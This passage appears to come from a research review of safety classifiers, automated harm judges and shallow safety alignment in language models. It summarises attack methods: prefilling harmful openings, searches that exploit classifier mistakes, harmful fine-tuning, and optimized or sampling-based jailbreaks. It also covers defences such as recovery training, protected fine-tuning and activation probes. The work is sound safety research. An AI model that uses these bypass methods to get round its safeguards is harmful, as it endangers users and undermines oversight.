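Much smaller models can do this too. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to interpret policies instead of memorizing them. They report that it matched or beat frontier models in seven areas of harm.

A specialized safety classifier may not be the right tool for a new rule. *SafePro* (2026) tested models on requests to professional AI agents and found that gpt-oss-safeguard with a custom policy did much better than Qwen3Guard, whose rules are fixed, but that general models prompted as judges did better than both. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with posts from the social network Bluesky. On randomly chosen posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own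 rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44.

### When labeled examples still help

Majumdar and colleagues also compared a written policy with examples of past decisions. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with ten typical examples of each violation. Only 27 of those posts broke the rules, so the two scores are effectively tied. Using the examples cost 2.7 times as much as using the policy with Gemini 3.5, and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6.

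Choosing the past violations most similar to each post made the results much worse, because the models flagged too many posts. Similarity search helped DAPT, which uses it differently. DAPT searches once, for training data with a mixture of labels. Majumdar and colleagues searched again for every post, and only among posts that Bluesky had moderated, so a harmless post could appear next to dozens of violations that resembled it.

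Retrieval can still work well. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that decides by a vote among retrieved precedents. In its test, the system caught 90.0% of hateful content, compared with 84.8% for a fine-tuned model and 55.8% for a model given no examples. The labels on the examples also matter. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit advertising, found that a model did worse with 32 unlabeled examples than with none.

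*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It takes 46 test sets from published language-processing papers, including several on hate speech, and replaces each paper's method with Jev, a commercial model that answers multiple-choice questions without any training. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original had been trained on the dataset's own labels.

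Jev most often fell short because human annotators had followed a convention that the label's name did not convey. In one hate speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev took the label literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150.

Stating such conventions in the prompt raised scores by only 2.5 points on average. Rewriting and tuning the questions using 500 labeled examples and a separate validation set raised them by 14.4. Fine-tuning on the same labels helped even more. On 13 tasks, applying LoRA to an open model with 27 billion parameters closed a median of 97% of the gap between Jev's untrained score and the published method's score. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

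A platform has far fewer labels than that on a rule's first day, so it makes more sense to start with a written policy and add labels as moderators make decisions. *LiSA* (2026) proposes a way to begin that process with very little data. Users report a guardrail's mistakes, and the system turns those reports into additional written policies without changing the underlying classifier.

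## Tests on models that generate text

Researchers test a safety classifier on texts that people have already labeled, but they can judge whether a chatbot's replies are harmful only after the model writes them. When there are thousands of replies, they usually leave that judgment to a safety classifier or to a language model prompted to act as one. They then report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a reply judged harmful.

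The judge's mistakes become part of the result. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 20 of 1,000 prompts. The judge catches 18 of them but also flags 3% of the 980 harmless replies. The study reports about 47 harmful replies, more than twice the true number.

Tests on generated text can still show how often a model writes harmful messages, whether a repaired reply still makes sense, and how easily further training would undo the model's safety. A classifier benchmark cannot show these things, but one with human labels measures misses and false alarms directly, and it gives every classifier the same texts. Two chatbots write different replies, and an automated judge may be more accurate on one chatbot's replies than on the other's.

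### Repairing a toxic reply

Beirami's earliest study on this subject dates from his time at Meta AI. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) built an automated attacker that generates natural-looking messages likely to provoke a toxic reply. They ran it in 100 conversations with DialoGPT, a small chatbot model. Human raters judged about 20% of the replies to the attacks toxic.

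Their defence works in two stages. The first is a check by a toxicity classifier called Toxic-bert, before the reply goes out. If Toxic-bert flags the reply, the second stage begins:

1. One interpretability tool finds the word in the reply that did most to make Toxic-bert flag it.
2. Another tool finds the word in the user's message that did most to make the chatbot produce that word.
3. The system masks the word in the user's message and generates a new reply.
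4. Toxic-bert checks the new reply, and the system masks more words if necessary.

The main baseline was a simpler defence in which the chatbot suggests a randomly chosen safe topic instead when the classifier flags a reply. Both defences removed 100% of toxic replies according to Toxic-bert, but the masking defence repeats until Toxic-bert no longer flags the reply, so its perfect score was expected and the human ratings are more informative. Raters gave the masking defence the highest scores for fluency and relevance, and gave the topic-changing defence poor scores for relevance. Each defence received 81 ratings, covering 27 conversations.

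A test on another model, GPT-2, gives a better idea of how much toxicity the masking removes. Mehrabi and colleagues used 100,000 prompts from a collection known to elicit toxic text from language models. One round of masking reduced the number of toxic replies by 81% according to Toxic-bert, 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to a third classifier. Toxic-bert is the least sensitive of the three, and the defence acts only on replies that Toxic-bert flags, which probably explains much of the gap. The researchers found that Perspective API's ratings matched people's most closely, so 31% is the most believable figure.

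The researchers also attacked DialoGPT by hand and got a toxic reply in 10% of cases. One round of masking cut those replies by 70%. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when no single word makes a reply toxic, as with the insult about snakes that Dinan and colleagues collected.

### Searching for failures with a classifier

Mehrabi and colleagues' defence uses a classifier to help repair replies, whereas *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) uses one to find failures. The paper's program repeatedly adjusts a prompt so that a safety classifier gives the model's reply a worse safety score. Both the model and the classifier were 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's LaMDA.

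A search like this finds whatever lowers the score, including the classifier's mistakes. The researchers therefore judged the results with a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier and with Perspective API. For each judge, the table gives the share of 200 prompts that were distinct and drew an unsafe reply.

| Source of the prompts | Classifier used in the search | Separate classifier | Separate classifier, reply only | Perspective API |
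|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Search that favours realistic prompts | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Search that scores only the reply | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Human-written prompts | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

More than half of the plain search's successes no longer counted as successes when the separate classifier judged them. Most of the rest no longer counted when that classifier received the reply without the prompt. The classifier was supposed to use the prompt only as context, but a toxic prompt could make it label a harmless reply unsafe. Some of the replies labeled unsafe were meaningless fragments of web code.

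Hiding the prompt from the classifier during the search removed this shortcut, and the reply-only success rate rose to 0.57. Measured with Perspective API, it was still 0.21. The separate classifier is also a LaMDA model, so it may share some weaknesses with the one used in the search.

The search also found a language that the classifier handled badly, German, although nobody had programmed it to look for one. LaMDA's training data was mostly English, and the researchers suspect that the classifier wrongly flagged some German replies. One version of the search produced only German prompts, and 94% of the replies to them were in German. The separate classifier counted 24% of these attempts as successes when it read the original replies, but 19% when it read English translations.

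Whether safety training seemed to help depended on what text the separate classifier received. Wichers and colleagues ran the plain search on a version of LaMDA that had received extra safety training based on human ratings. When the classifier received both prompt and reply, the search's success rate was 0.18, down from 0.33 for the original model. When it received only the reply, the rate was 0.20, up from 0.12.

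The researchers also trained the original model to avoid unsafe replies to 224 prompts that their searches had found, then ran the searches again. The plain search's success rate fell from 0.33 to 0.02, and the reply-only search's fell from 0.42 to 0.11. This test was harder than the fixed later rounds in the imitation study because the search could adapt to the retrained model. But the training prompts came from the same kind of search, so the result does not show how well the model would resist attacks by people or other programs.

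The texts were also very short. Prompts had six tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers judged replies of 15 tokens. Many kinds of harmful text, such as detailed instructions, do not fit in 15 tokens.

### How far to trust the judge

Later work found similar problems with larger models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with more than 6,000 human labels of replies to attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This result overstates how poorly they perform in ordinary use, because people labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out refusals that are easy to judge.

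The errors matter most when an attack generates many replies and needs only one success. A judge with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply will flag at least one in a batch of 100 about 63% of the time. In one comparison, an attack of this kind had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Replies were also especially hard to judge when the attack used a judge's score to guide its search. One judge had an AUC of 0.48 on these replies, compared with 0.64 on replies from a similar attack without that guidance.

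Judges sometimes disagree about what counts as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same replies from two Llama models. Under one judge, Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable to an attack than Llama 3 (4.4% versus 1.9%), mainly because the judge did not count many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews as harmful. Under another, Llama 3 appeared more vulnerable (7.7% versus 3.5%) because the judge flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels, all by the first author, showed little difference (4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3).

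All eight judges rated a second attack more effective than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Even a poor judge can therefore identify the more effective attack when the difference is large, but it may not when the difference is only a few points.

### Safety training and the first few words

The third study found large differences. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked where in a reply safety training has its effect. They compared Llama 2 and Gemma models before and after that training, using 330 harmful requests.

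The safety-trained models nearly always refused, and about 96% of their replies began with one of a few stock phrases. Much of their safety came from those phrases, because even a model trained only to continue text will usually follow an apology with a refusal. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

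The researchers then measured how much safety training had changed the models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer:

divergence = Σ p_trained(w) × log(p_trained(w) / p_untrained(w))

The sum covers every possible next token w, and the result is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The result was high for the first few tokens of the answer and much lower afterwards. Training had made the models unlikely to begin a harmful answer but had done little to stop them from continuing one.

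The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the model almost never gives the answer, and an ordinary safety test detects no problem. But if someone else supplies the opening, only the second factor matters. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained Llama 2 model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

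Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example replies do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback only on replies that it generates, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely generates replies that open with harmful text. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that even a full refusal teaches the model little after its opening, because the later words follow naturally from the earlier ones. It argues that the weakness extends beyond the start of a reply, since harmful text inserted in the middle can also lead the model to produce more of it.

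In Qi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. When Wan and colleagues applied this strict standard to one judge's scores for their own set of replies, the success rate was 1.3%, compared with 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or higher. Qi and colleagues' figures therefore probably leave out many partly harmful replies.

### Training a model to recover

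The first remedy trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal came directly after the request, and in the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The researchers also included harmless requests paired with the model's original answers so that the model would stay useful.

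The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 2 before and after this training. Where an attack has two rows, the researchers used two sets of requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized text added to the request, first set | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimized text added to the request, second set | 65.6 | 19.0 |
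| Many sampling settings tried, first set | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Many sampling settings tried, second set | 84.3 | 1.0 |

On a standard test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model did very well when the researchers supplied the opening, the situation that the training imitated. It did less well against optimized text, which still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. Because the comparison is with the original model, some of the improvement may come from extra practice at refusing rather than from the harmful openings.

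### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

The second remedy is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the early tokens of its replies changed most. Harmless data also raised the rate, to 22.1% after ten steps on a dataset of conversation summaries.

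Qi and colleagues' method limits how far the early tokens can move. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the customer's examples. The new method multiplies each token's training signal by a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + r^β)

Here r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. When training starts, r and the weight are both 1. As r grows, the weight shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When r reaches 10, the weight is 0.02 if β is 2 but 0.89 if β is 0.1, so the model can keep learning the customer's task in the later part of the reply.

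With this method, training on the harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for full ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting the early tokens in particular was important, since the rate was 86.2% with β at 0.1 throughout. With β at 2 throughout, the rate was 0.5%, but the model learned hardly anything from a set of math problems, scoring 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4% with the researchers' mixed setting.

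For harmless data, a much simpler change explains most of the benefit. The new method also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, while the ordinary fine-tuning in the main comparison did not. An additional experiment separated the two changes:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary, gradual start | New method, gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
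| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

A company worried only about accidental damage could get nearly all of the protection from the gradual start. Against deliberately harmful data, the company needs the new method. The gradual start matters there too, because without it the new method's rate on the harmful examples was 29.1%.

### Later measurements of depth

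Qi and colleagues tested the first remedy by supplying at most 40 tokens of a harmful answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied 500 tokens to a Gemma 2 model that had received the same kind of recovery training. The model refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary model almost never refused. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the researchers looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens and would have missed cases where the model switched to harmless text without using one.

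The training was also easy to undo. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the refusal rate with 100 tokens supplied fell from 90% to 10%. Whether recovery training makes models refuse more harmless requests depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues write that it causes many more such refusals, and they report an increase for Llama 2, but the Gemma model refused 12.8% of harmless requests designed to look harmful, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary version.

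Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got a deeper effect by ordering safety training from easy examples to hard ones. They measured how much training lowered the log probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with theirs. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token became about 27 times less likely with standard training and about 8,000 times less likely with theirs.

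Standard training evidently has some effect beyond the opening, so "shallow" is a matter of degree. A much deeper effect still did not make the models safe. When Kumar and colleagues supplied a harmful opening, attacks on three models succeeded 15% to 29% of the time, down from 34% to 60% without the deeper effect.

Another approach has the model assess the request before it replies. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a system in which most of the change from safety training occurs in this assessment, around the point where the model makes its decision. Overwriting the decision still changes how safe the reply is, so the decision is itself a sensitive point.

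Zhang and colleagues instead check the reply while the model is writing it. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) reports that a simple probe on a model's activations can distinguish harmful requests from safe ones before the reply begins, but does little better than chance once the model has started to comply. Zhang and colleagues also got poor results from activations at ordinary words, but when they inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, a probe at those markers was more than 99.5% accurate.

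Their defence inserts the markers at regular intervals and stops the reply if the probe detects harm. It stopped at least 99.7% of replies after 500 harmful tokens and flagged only 0.4% of the harmless requests designed to look harmful. It also kept working after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning. The probe is a small safety classifier. The researchers tested it with four existing attacks, none designed to fool it. The defence works only while the operator controls the software that runs the model, because anyone running their own copy can remove the check.
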